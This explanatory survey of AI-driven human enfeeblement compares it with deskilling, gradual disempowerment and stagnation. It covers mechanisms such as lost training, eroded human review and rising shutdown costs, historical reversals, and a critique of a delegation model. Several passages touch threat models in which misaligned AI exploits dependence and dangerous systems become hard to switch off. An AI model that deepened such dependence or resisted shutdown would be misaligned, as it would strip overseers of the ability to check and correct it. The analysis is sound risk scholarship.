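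Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that care is the most important thing people stand to lose, ahead of knowledge and autonomy. He begins with Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" and says the gravest danger is that nothing would matter to the passengers. By "care" he means practical involvement with people and projects, which need not be affectionate or moral, so a drug cartel cares about its business in this sense.

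Rousse divides care into four skills. The first is receptivity, the capacity to be struck by something one was not looking for, which is harder when an app has already chosen the options. The second is putting a vague concern into words. He gives the example of the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognize and organize against mistreatment at work, and he fears that people who let AI draft their arguments will skip the effort of finding such words. The third is committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and an AI that always recommends the best option might train people out of it. The fourth is coordinating with others by making requests and promises and holding each other to them, which people would practice less if AI agents handled all the scheduling and negotiation.

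Rousse's argument is conceptual, and he offers no measurements showing that these skills are declining. He also makes Russell's view sound narrower than it is, since Russell had told 80,000 Hours that a loss of purpose would be a disaster. Rousse adds an explanation of how convenience could gradually weaken people's sense of purpose. That loss could affect whether enfeeblement is reversible, because people who had lost their know-how might work hard to regain it if they still cared about the future. If they cared about nothing, like the last humans in Campbell's "Twilight", they would have no reason to try.

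| Account | What people lose | Who loses it | Must AI fail or be misaligned? | Is the loss itself the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Know-how, autonomy and purpose | Humanity, over generations | No | Yes, he calls it a disaster in itself |
| Critch and Krueger | Physical and mental strength, including sound decision-making | Individuals and institutions | Not for the weakening, though misaligned AI may do the final damage | No, it makes extinction more likely |
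| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Know-how and self-government | Humanity | No | Undesirable in itself, but listed as a contributor to existential risk |
| Grey and Segerie | Skills, judgment, agency and social ties | Individuals first, then society | No, though some of their examples involve bad advice | It is one part of a gradual loss of human power |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | A workable alternative to the AI | Organizations and society | No | No, it makes a dangerous system harder to switch off |
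| Krook | Autonomy, then skills | Humanity | No, the AI acts in people's interests | Yes |
| Rousse | The capacity to care | Individuals and communities | No, designing for convenience is enough | Yes |

These differences would matter to a government that wanted to prevent enfeeblement. Imagine a country where AI runs the power grid and 5,000 engineers practise restarting it by hand every year, while everyone else spends the day on entertainment that AI has chosen for them. The country could survive without AI control of its grid, but Rousse would probably call most of its people enfeebled. Now imagine a neighbouring country full of devoted parents, musicians and campaigners, where nobody knows how to restart the grid. Rousse would worry less about these people, but a long AI failure could kill many of them. Their government could greatly reduce that danger by training and paying 5,000 engineers,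 but it is much less clear how any government could make people care.

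## How does enfeeblement differ from deskilling, disempowerment and stagnation?

Enfeeblement overlaps with deskilling, gradual disempowerment and permanent stagnation, and writers on AI risk often conflate them. Grey and Segerie, for example, define enfeeblement as an erosion of both "human capabilities and agency". Three tests help to separate the four ideas. The ability test is whether people can still do what their civilization needs, the power test is whether people still decide what happens, and the progress test is whether civilization still advances, whoever does the inventing.

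To steer a civilization, people need the competence to judge the options and enough authority that others act on their choice. Enfeeblement is the loss of that competence. Citizens whose dictator ignores them are disempowered because they lack authority, but they are not enfeebled if they could still run the country well.

### Deskilling

Discussions of deskilling usually start with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith. Braverman argued that managers moved the planning, calculation and record-keeping of each craft into an office, and left workers on the shop floor to follow instructions. One of his examples was the computer-controlled machine tool. A machinist used to study a drawing, plan the cuts and make them. Once programmers planned the cuts, an employer could hire someone with much less training to load the machine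 and watch it. Braverman thought managers wanted this because it lowered wages and gave them control over the work.

Critics reply that employers can also make money by giving workers more training and freedom. Census figures also don't obviously show a collapse of craft work. Craftsmen and foremen made up about 11 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 14 per cent in 1970. Braverman distrusted such figures, partly because they leave out the skills that farmers and farm labourers learned from experience. Farm work fell from about 38 per cent of jobs to 3 per cent over the same period.

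Even if Braverman was right, the machinists' knowledge moved to the programmers, who could teach it to other people. In enfeeblement, the knowledge moves to machines or disappears, and no human has it any more.

Suppose every radiologist in one country forgets how to read a chest X-ray without AI. That would be deskilling, and it might kill patients during a computer failure, but it would not be enfeeblement. Enfeeblement would require a much broader and lasting loss, both of the skills civilization cannot run without and of the teaching and toolmaking skills people would need to restore them. It would also require that nobody could still do the work, including retired doctors and doctors abroad.

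Ordinary deskilling is often temporary. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the easiest of three training harms to treat, at least in principle, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest to notice, because doctors start to fail assessments they used to pass. Both advantages depend on people who once had the skill. Two generations after AI displaced the practice, no doctor would have an earlier score to compare with, and no teacher could demonstrate the skill.

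No sharp line separates deskilling from enfeeblement. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, recommends treating deskilling as a gradual process rather than a sudden loss of skill. A society could likewise be partly enfeebled, for example if it could still repair its water system but no longer design a new one.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. These systems serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a more important reason may be that the systems have never been able to function without people, so they have had to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and willing to take part.

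Firms pay people because they need their labour. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so wage earners largely decide what firms produce. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages and with them their influence as customers.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to keep his police loyal, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automating the police might remove that constraint.

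The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful beliefs can spread widely, but a belief that ruins the people who hold it eventually has too few people left to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however much harm it did.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another could shift the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Competition also makes restraint harder, since a company or country that insisted on human workers could lose ground to one that didn't, and these problems could all arise without an AI system seeking power.

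In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks, and rapid economic growth hides the change. In the more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. A farmer could then know how to grow wheat and still starve because she had no land. She would be disempowered but not enfeebled, so training would not help her.

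"Rentier states" are a partial precedent. Their governments live on oil revenue or other outside income rather than on taxes from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can afford to ignore its people when it doesn't need their money. The citizens may include excellent engineers and lawyers and still have little power. But the effect is not automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they are at most a weak version of the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

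People can also lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, treats a person as disempowered when their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. By this standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is not disempowered. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a person who cares about a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their view. The person could have written an accurate comment themselves, so they still have the skill, but their action no longer expresses their values.

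Sharma and colleagues judge how people's lives go while the technology works, so their definition does not by itself count dependence as a loss of power.

Critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the end of human wages would not by itself make AI systems rich, because the income would go to the machines' human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among endless copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, a small group of owners and officials would more likely hold extreme power. The response offers a guess that a future in which researchers solve the technical problem of aligning AI with human wishes, but all humans still lose power, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned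 AI.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) argument that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, so the example does not show that humans would lose power to machines.

The outcome of this argument matters little for enfeeblement. If forty people owned every important machine and none of them knew how the machines worked, humanity would have kept some power but could still have lost its ability.

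Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He has good historical support, but workers who resisted in the past could usually threaten to withhold something their opponents needed, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this threat would become ineffective. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, while employers and governments still need people.

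### Stagnation

The third related idea, Bostrom's permanent stagnation, concerns progress. It includes civilizations that collapse and never recover, level off short of technological maturity, or repeatedly collapse and rebuild. A civilization could level off without anyone losing a skill. Its engineers could maintain everything they inherited and train their successors well, yet never advance much further.

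The philosopher William MacAskill explains in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) how stagnation could happen. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. If birth rates stay low and the population shrinks, the number of researchers will eventually shrink too. MacAskill thinks a long stall would be dangerous because humanity would spend more time with technologies that can destroy it and no means of defending against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who cannot stay safe by keeping still. But he expects that, given enough time, some country would probably develop a culture that restarted growth, so a stall need not be permanent.

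MacAskill sees advanced AI as one possible escape from stagnation, because machines could do the research that a shrinking population could not. *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a worldwide pause in AI research would make stagnation more likely. If AI is a remedy for stagnation, it could also bring enfeeblement closer, because machines that do all the research would keep knowledge growing but remove most of the practical reasons to become a scientist.

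An enfeebled humanity could therefore live through the fastest progress in history. Machines might cure every disease, build cities on Mars and prove theorems that no human could follow, while people knew less each decade about how any of it worked. Economic growth, patent counts and life expectancy would all look excellent. A government relying on those figures would have no warning of enfeeblement, because they measure what a civilization produces, not whether its people could produce it themselves.

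Humanity could also be enfeebled and stagnant at once if the machines only maintained what already existed, as they do in Campbell's "Twilight".

### Five cases

The tests give a different set of answers for each of the following cases.

| Case | Can people still do it? | Do people still decide? | Does civilization still advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who have lost one diagnostic skill | Yes, apart from that skill | Yes | Yes | Deskilling |
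| Competent citizens of an oil state that does not need them | Yes | Hardly | Possibly | Disempowerment |
| A ruler who can do nothing but is obeyed | The ruler cannot, but the servants can | The ruler does | Depends on the servants | Enfeeblement only if all the servants are machines and nobody else has the skills |
| The passengers in *WALL-E* | No | Barely, until the captain switches off the autopilot | Apparently not | Enfeeblement, disempowerment and stagnation, though not permanent |
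| A skilled society that has stopped inventing | Yes | Yes | No | Stagnation |

A king who cannot cook, build or read a map is no threat to civilization while his ministers can, and he has real power because they obey him. If obedient machines replaced the ministers and everyone else were as helpless as the king, humanity would keep its power, in the sense that the machines would do what people told them, but it would have lost its ability.

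The value of that power would depend on whether the king can tell when a minister is wrong. Kings often kept rival advisers for this reason, and people could ask several AI systems to check one another. That would help if the systems made different mistakes. But if companies had trained them all on much the same data, they might share a mistake, and no human would be competent to notice it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a more favourable view of such an arrangement, arguing that well-aligned AI would be wiser and less selfish than people, so handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control over what happens to them. That may be right as long as the AI is well aligned, but people without the relevant skills would largely have to trust that it is.

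### How each loss can cause the other

Lost skill can weaken oversight, as in the parliament that keeps its legal right to set energy policy but cannot check the machines' work. It can also weaken people's bargaining power. Braverman's machinist could win concessions by threatening to leave, because a replacement needed years of training. An employer could much more quickly replace the person who loaded the computer-controlled machine.

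Disempowerment can in turn remove the reasons to train people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded public education partly because they needed skilled workers and capable soldiers. In their examples, South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in their people for such reasons, and the educated population helped bring about democracy about two generations later. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers would have less reason to pay for good schools, although voters could still demand them as long as their votes counted.

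Training could start to decline before AI is ready to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to take over structural engineering by the time she graduates may choose another subject, and a firm that expects the same may close its apprenticeship scheme. If enough people do this, engineers will become scarce even if AI turns out worse than expected, and employers may then have to use it anyway.

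## Why would dependence on AI grow and become hard to undo?

Enfeeblement requires a ratchet, a process that moves easily in one direction and is hard to reverse. Otherwise people could delegate work to AI, dislike the results and take the work back. Five mechanisms might make delegation work this way: those who hold back lose to competitors, people stop teaching skills soon after they stop practicing them, organizations rebuild their systems around AI, people lose the ability to judge the work, and each function added to AI makes shutting it down more disruptive.

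### Competition punishes those who hold back

A hospital that lets an accurate AI system read its X-rays helps its patients and saves money. If it refuses so that its radiologists stay in practice, it bears the whole loss itself, but most of the benefit goes to other people, who would live in a society where doctors could still read X-rays without AI decades later.

The law may add to the pressure to use AI. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argued that American malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use AI for some diagnoses. A doctor is negligent if their care falls below an accepted standard, which it would if they ignored a machine that was demonstrably better than human specialists. A doctor who overrules the machine also takes a serious legal risk, because the machine is usually right. In some states the standard is whatever doctors customarily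 do, so the pressure would begin there only once most doctors used AI.

Berz argues for a narrower duty in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Doctors would have to adopt or rely on AI only where institutions have endorsed it and doctors can understand it well enough to make an informed judgment. A hospital could then lawfully wait longer to adopt AI, but it would still face the difference in cost.

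A rule that binds every competitor could weaken this mechanism. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to cut safety, because regulators must approve each drug and companies are liable for harm, so no company gains an advantage by skipping tests. Malpractice law doesn't currently protect human skill in this way, since courts consider whether a patient received good care, not whether anyone will be able to provide it decades from now. Froomkin and colleagues therefore propose changing the standard to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the doctor and the machine.

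Such rules would be easier to keep in some fields than in others. A country that required human radiologists would lose little to its neighbours, because few patients travel abroad for an X-ray. But an army might lose a war if it waited for human decisions while its enemy's machines acted in milliseconds.

Adoption can also encourage further adoption. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it, as *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains.

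Suppose that clinics choose, one after another, between an AI service and a human one. If neither service had any customers, half of the clinics would value the AI service 10 points more, and half would value the human service 10 points more. Each clinic that joins a service makes it 0.1 points better for everyone who joins later, perhaps by lowering its price. If, by chance, the AI service gets more than 100 clinics ahead, its lead is worth more than 10 points, so every later clinic chooses it, including those that would otherwise prefer the human service. When the lead reaches 1,000, a government would have to offer each of those clinics an incentive worth more than 90 points to choose the human service, though at the start they would have chosen it without any incentive.

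Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo a technological lock-in. The winning technology need not be the better one. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), showed that the outcome can be inefficient even if every individual choice is rational. Expectations can make lock-in worse, because people avoid a technology they expect others to abandon.

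Lock-in can still end. *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's page about Arthur's work, illustrates lock-in with Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over AltaVista, but Myspace and AltaVista were both ahead at first, and users left them for a better product of the same kind. If people switched AI suppliers in the same way, they would still be just as dependent on AI.

### Practice stops, then teaching stops

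Beginners usually learn a profession by doing its easier work under supervision. If AI takes over that work, training places disappear along with the jobs. Froomkin and colleagues expect this to happen in any medical specialty where machines displace doctors, and they think demand for radiologists could eventually fall almost to zero. Students who expect this may avoid the specialty even before the jobs disappear, as in the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised medical schools to stop training radiologists. Following his advice would have been a mistake, since American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

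A hypothetical profession has 4,000 people who work from age 25 to 65, with 100 people at each year of age. Each year 100 retire and 100 trainees replace them. The table shows what happens if training stops completely, and what happens if a quarter of the usual trainees still enter.

| Years after the change | Workforce with no trainees | Age of the youngest, with no trainees | Workforce with 25 trainees a year |
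|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 25 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 35 | 3,250 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 45 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 55 | 1,750 |
| 40 | 0 | none left | 1,000 |

With no trainees, half of the workforce has gone after 20 years and all of it after 40. If a newcomer needs ten years of supervised practice, the last group of replacements must start by year 30, when 1,000 experienced people are still at work and nobody has noticed a shortage. Retired members could teach for a few years longer, but the calculation assumes that everyone stays fully skilled until retirement, which is unlikely if a machine has been doing the work since year 0.

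The last column shows how this mechanism could fail. With a small but steady intake, the profession shrinks to 1,000 people and stays at that size. Those 1,000 could train a larger intake if the country needed one. The market might not pay for them, but a government could. Froomkin and colleagues, for example, consider taxing medical AI to support a corps of expert radiologists. Such funding would be hard to sustain for decades, because every finance minister would see a budget line for people whose work a machine does better. People would also need a reason to apply, and Russell's worry is that the incentives to learn would vanish.

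### Organizations rebuild their systems around AI

At first, an AI system usually takes over a job that was designed for people. If the system fails, a person can use the same workspace to do the job the old way. Later, managers notice that they no longer need a workspace for a person.

Some large warehouses already work like this with ordinary software. Workers put each product wherever there is free space, so toothpaste may sit between a novel and a drill, and a computer records the location. This saves room and time. But if the computer lost its records, even experienced workers could not find products from memory, because the shelves follow no order that a person could learn. They would have to sort the whole building before they could work without the computer.

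Dependence can also be built into a machine's design. The American F-117 stealth aircraft was shaped to avoid radar, which made it so unstable that computers had to correct its flight continuously. No pilot, however skilled, could have flown it without them, so returning to manual control would have required a different aircraft.

The warehouse could return to a human procedure within weeks, but the aircraft never could. A society's AI systems would probably include both kinds, and the proportion would depend on whether designers had to provide a manual mode. A regulator could require one in power stations and hospitals, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat. Many current AI systems slow this mechanism down because they read documents, write emails and use software made for people, which leaves the human procedure in place. That could change once most messages in a supply chain pass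 between machines and nobody needs them to be readable.

### People who cannot do the work cannot judge it

People can take a task back from a machine in time only if somebody notices that the machine is doing it badly. The usual safeguard is a human reviewer, but Froomkin and colleagues describe how a hospital could gradually lose it. At first the hospital keeps all its doctors to check the machine, so its costs rise. Then insurers look for savings, and the hospital keeps fewer doctors, each with more cases. The doctors have less time for each case and begin to miss subtle errors, although they remain legally responsible. Eventually they refuse to carry that legal risk, or the insurers decide that they add too little to be worth paying.

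Records can hide errors too. Suppose an AI system always gives the same wrong diagnosis for a certain set of symptoms, and doctors always act on it. The hospital's database then fills up with cases treated for the wrong disease. Engineers can't learn from this data that another diagnosis would have led to better results, because nobody has tried one.

A comment published by Equitable Growth, an American think tank, disputes this. It argues that hospitals cannot remove human doctors, because diagnoses are categories that people invented and doctors judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. The objection is persuasive where the answer is clear, as when a surgeon opens the patient and finds no tumour. It is weaker for a treatment that slightly shortens the lives of patients who would have died at about that age anyway. The comment does raise a possible problem further in the future,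 when machines recommend treatments they cannot explain.

The strength of this mechanism therefore depends on how easily people can check results. Anyone can score a weather forecast the next day without knowing any meteorology, but hardly anyone could tell, even after twenty years, whether an economic policy had lowered the country's growth by half a per cent. For the harder cases, people could keep a comparison group that does not follow the machine's advice, one of the remedies Froomkin and colleagues discuss. But if the machine really is better, patients in the comparison group get worse care so that others can check it, and few would volunteer.

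### Every added function makes switching off more expensive

Switching off an AI system that only schedules a city's buses would disrupt travel for a week. If the system also runs the traffic lights, ambulances and water pumps, switching it off would disrupt those services too, which is far more serious than losing the bus schedule.

The difficulty of shutting AI down can grow faster than the number of functions it performs, because the functions rely on one another. Pumps need electricity, repair crews need telephones to know where to go, and the telephone network also needs electricity. Ten functions have 45 possible pairs, and twenty have 190. Most pairs will not matter, but engineers planning a shutdown would have to find out which ones do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a further, political obstacle: by the time people know which controls they want, groups with an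 interest in keeping the technology have formed and obstruct those controls. With AI, these groups could include patients who like their free diagnoses and the companies that provide them.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could easily control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people know enough, control has become slow and costly.

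Collingridge's dilemma fits enfeeblement imperfectly. Collingridge argued that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change, but people have foreseen this harm since E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). They lack evidence strong enough to persuade a company or a government to give up an immediate benefit. The later stage, when the technology is hard to change, might be worse than Collingridge supposed, because people who could no longer judge the machines' work might still not see the harm.

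Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma, which include keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. He warned against long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure. Data centres and chip factories have most of these features, but human professions are also slow to build. A company can start renting an AI system in an afternoon, whereas a surgeon needs more than a decade of training. This difference alone would make delegation easier to begin than to reverse.

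He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations in case it did. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the forecast came true. Companies that build computing capacity for the AI use they expect could cause that use in the same way.

Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for leaving out much of the politics. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful interests.

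### Having the right to withdraw, and being able to

All five mechanisms can operate while people keep every legal power they have today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegation that is "reversible in practice" from delegation that people have only a "nominal right to withdraw". To use that right, people need enough information to recognize a problem, time to respond, and a workable way to stop the system while keeping essential services running.

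Suppose a tax office has the right to cancel its AI contract with 30 days' notice. If hiring and training enough tax inspectors would take two years, the office could not use that right without losing most of its revenue for those two years. Its backup might also be less independent than it looks. For example, a second AI system in the same data centre would stop in the same power cut. Extra copies of a faulty system would keep the service running, but they would also make the system harder to shut down.

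*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is a conceptual analysis and contains no data on how many organizations are in this position. It also stresses that a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. The tax office, for example, cannot reverse its decision in 30 days, but it can in two years. This distinction matters for the ratchet because the five mechanisms are good reasons to expect reversal to be slow and expensive, but they would make enfeeblement permanent only if they blocked every attempt at reversal, including one that took a century.

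### Technologies that people did give up

Sweden's schools moved heavily to tablets and laptops during the 2010s. In 2023 its government paid schools to buy printed textbooks and set out to end a requirement that preschools use digital tools. Ten-year-olds' reading scores had fallen between 2016 and 2021, although the pandemic and other changes make it hard to say how much of the drop screens caused. Going back to printed books was fairly easy because publishers still produced them, teachers had learned from them as children, and a school could change one subject at a time.

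The Netherlands gave up electronic voting machines entirely. Most Dutch voters were using them in 2006, when campaigners obtained one and showed that they could tamper with it. Within two years the government had gone back to paper ballots and pencils. Almost anyone can learn to count ballots in a few minutes, and a result that arrives some hours later does no harm. In 2009, Germany's constitutional court ruled against the voting machines used there, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. The court protected people's ability to check elections while they still had it.

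Japan shows that a country can stop using a technology it relies on heavily. Nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and fourteen months later none was running. People used less power, and utilities burned more imported gas, coal and oil, at great expense. The utilities could do this because the other power stations already existed and their operators knew how to run them. Japan later restarted some of its reactors.

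The closest case to enfeeblement involves a human skill, navigating by the stars. The United States Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn it in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary. The Academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. Textbooks, instruments and teachers were still available because merchant navy officers had continued to learn the skill for their licences.

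Attempts to leave a dominant technology can also fail. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 city computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system. In 2017 its council voted to go back, after complaints that included trouble exchanging documents with people who still used Microsoft's software. Increasing returns explain part of the reversal, and local politics also played a role.

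In the four successful cases, the alternative was still in use somewhere or needed little skill. People also saw a reason to change and acted within about twenty years, while many who remembered the old way were still working. None of these cases involved reviving a profession whose members had all died.

For most uses of AI today, these conditions still hold. A newspaper that regretted using AI to write its articles could hire journalists next month. The conditions would weaken at different speeds. The retirement example suggests that a field that stopped training people altogether could run out of teachers within a few decades. Unlike voting machines and reactors, AI can also take over many kinds of work at once. Japan replaced nuclear power with gas, but a similar switch would not free a country from AI if AI also ran the gas plants, the shipping and the fuel contracts.

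## What do mathematical models of dependence show?

No society has handed most of its work to AI and then tried to take it back, so nobody has observed whether the dependence would be permanent. In 2026, several groups of researchers studied the question with mathematical models, which can show only what follows from their assumptions.

Most of the models involve basins of attraction. Imagine a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The ball rolls to the bottom of the valley on its side of the ridge, and all the starting points that lead to the same valley make up that valley's basin of attraction. In these models, one valley represents a state in which people do most of their own work and stay skilled, and the other a state in which they delegate almost everything and have lost their skills. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a push that carries it over the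 ridge sends it into the other valley, where it stays.

In a model where people become trapped in dependence, the barrier to regaining skill depends on AI. If the AI systems failed or a government banned them, the barrier might disappear, and people might drift back towards skill without any special effort. A model can therefore contain a trap that holds people while AI is available without implying that the loss of skill would outlast AI. The trap matters as long as the AI systems keep running, but if a solar storm destroyed them, the important question would be whether people could relearn the skills without them.

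### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is human capability, with 1 meaning full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time at this rate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign describes learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (1 − D) means people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and (1 − H) slows their progress as they approach full competence. The factor (H + ε) means people learn faster when they already know more. The small number ε, usually 0.01, is their capacity to relearn from nothing through education or training. The part after the minus sign describes forgetting, which happens at a rate β and is faster when people delegate more or have more skill to lose.

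Delegation changes as follows:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. When K is greater than H, the AI does better work than people, so they delegate more, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The rest of the equation represents social pressure, which depends on the average level of delegation, D̄, and has strength δ. The factors D and (1 − D) keep the share D between 0 and 1.

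Together, the equations form a loop. People who delegate practice less, so their capability falls. This increases the AI's advantage over them, so they delegate still more. If K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with complete delegation.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. These people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. The AI was unavailable in 5 per cent of the steps. When K was below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. Capability fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. The paper's title refers to a result in ecology that a richer food supply for prey can destabilize the whole predator-prey system.

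The threshold of 0.85 depends on how skilled people are when the AI arrives, how much they already delegate and how much chance affects them. When Park and colleagues solved the equations without random variation, people who started with a capability of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent of their tasks stayed close to full capability at every K below 1. The threshold also depends on the AI's "scope", the proportion of cognitive tasks it can perform. Park and colleagues set scope at 0.7, though it appears in neither of the equations above. When they varied the model's settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92.

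To place real AI systems on this scale, Park and colleagues divided each system's scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. On this measure, the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. They treat the figures as upper bounds, because AI systems may do better on tests than in real work.

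The simulations also suggest that unreliable AI protects people's skills, because each failure forces them to practise. At K = 0.9, capability settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed, and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Compulsory practice had a similar effect. When Park and colleagues required people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, capability settled at 0.305 instead of 0.159, an improvement of 92 per cent but still less than a third of full competence. People kept just over half of full competence only when the requirement rose to 40 per cent.

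### What the data can test

Park and colleagues based the rates of forgetting in their model on studies of students, endoscopists, pilots and users of satellite navigation. They fitted each rate to a single measured decline, so these studies cannot test whether the equations have the right form.

For a stronger test, Park and colleagues used 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Nobody had measured how much of their mathematics these students delegated, so the researchers used each country's level of internet adoption as a stand-in for D. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores.

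Internet adoption is a poor measure of delegation, because a student can use the internet to avoid mathematics or to learn it. Schools also changed their curricula during those years, and many closed during the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish what caused the decline.

Even if technology did cause the decline, the scores provide little evidence about whether there is a threshold. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 to 472 in 19 years, and many simple curves can describe a slow decline. The model fits that average only slightly better than an ordinary S-shaped decline with no threshold. The model's distinctive prediction is a sudden collapse followed by a failure to recover, and the scores show neither. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical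 fact".

### How long would recovery take?

Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation can test this. Suppose that people have lost all their capability and then stop delegating, so that H starts at 0 and D stays at 0. The forgetting part of the equation disappears, and the time they need to reach a capability of H is:

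t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

With ε = 0.01, people reach a capability of 0.8 after about 5.9/α units of time, compared with about 2.4/α with ε = 0.25. Recovery takes only about two and a half times as long when the capacity for relearning, ε, is 25 times smaller, because the time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε rather than with 1/ε. Even if ε were a million times smaller than 0.01, recovery would take only a little over three times as long as at 0.01, and the loss is permanent only if ε is exactly zero.

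Recovery is faster than it first appears because learning speeds up. With α = 0.05, capability initially grows by 0.0005 per unit of time. By the time people have regained a tenth of full competence, it grows ten times as fast. In their supplement, Park and colleagues estimate that people would need about 2,000 units to get from 0 to 0.5, but the equation gives about 92. The larger figure is the time people would need to reach full competence if learning stayed at its initial speed.

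The same paper also reports recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 units for ε = 0.25. The equation gives almost the same times for a climb from 0.01 to 0.5.

How many years this means depends on the unit of time. The supplement's baseline rates are 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting. If one unit is a month, people who started with full capability would have about 3 per cent of it left after ten years of complete delegation. If they then stopped delegating, they would recover to 80 per cent in less than eight years.

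With slower learning, recovery can take centuries. The fit to the PISA scores gave a learning rate of 0.013, and if that is a yearly rate, people starting from nothing would need about 460 years to reach 80 per cent. But the same fit gave a forgetting rate of only 0.004, so people would lose about 4 per cent of their capability in a decade of complete delegation. Neither set of rates produces both a large loss within ten years and a recovery that takes centuries.

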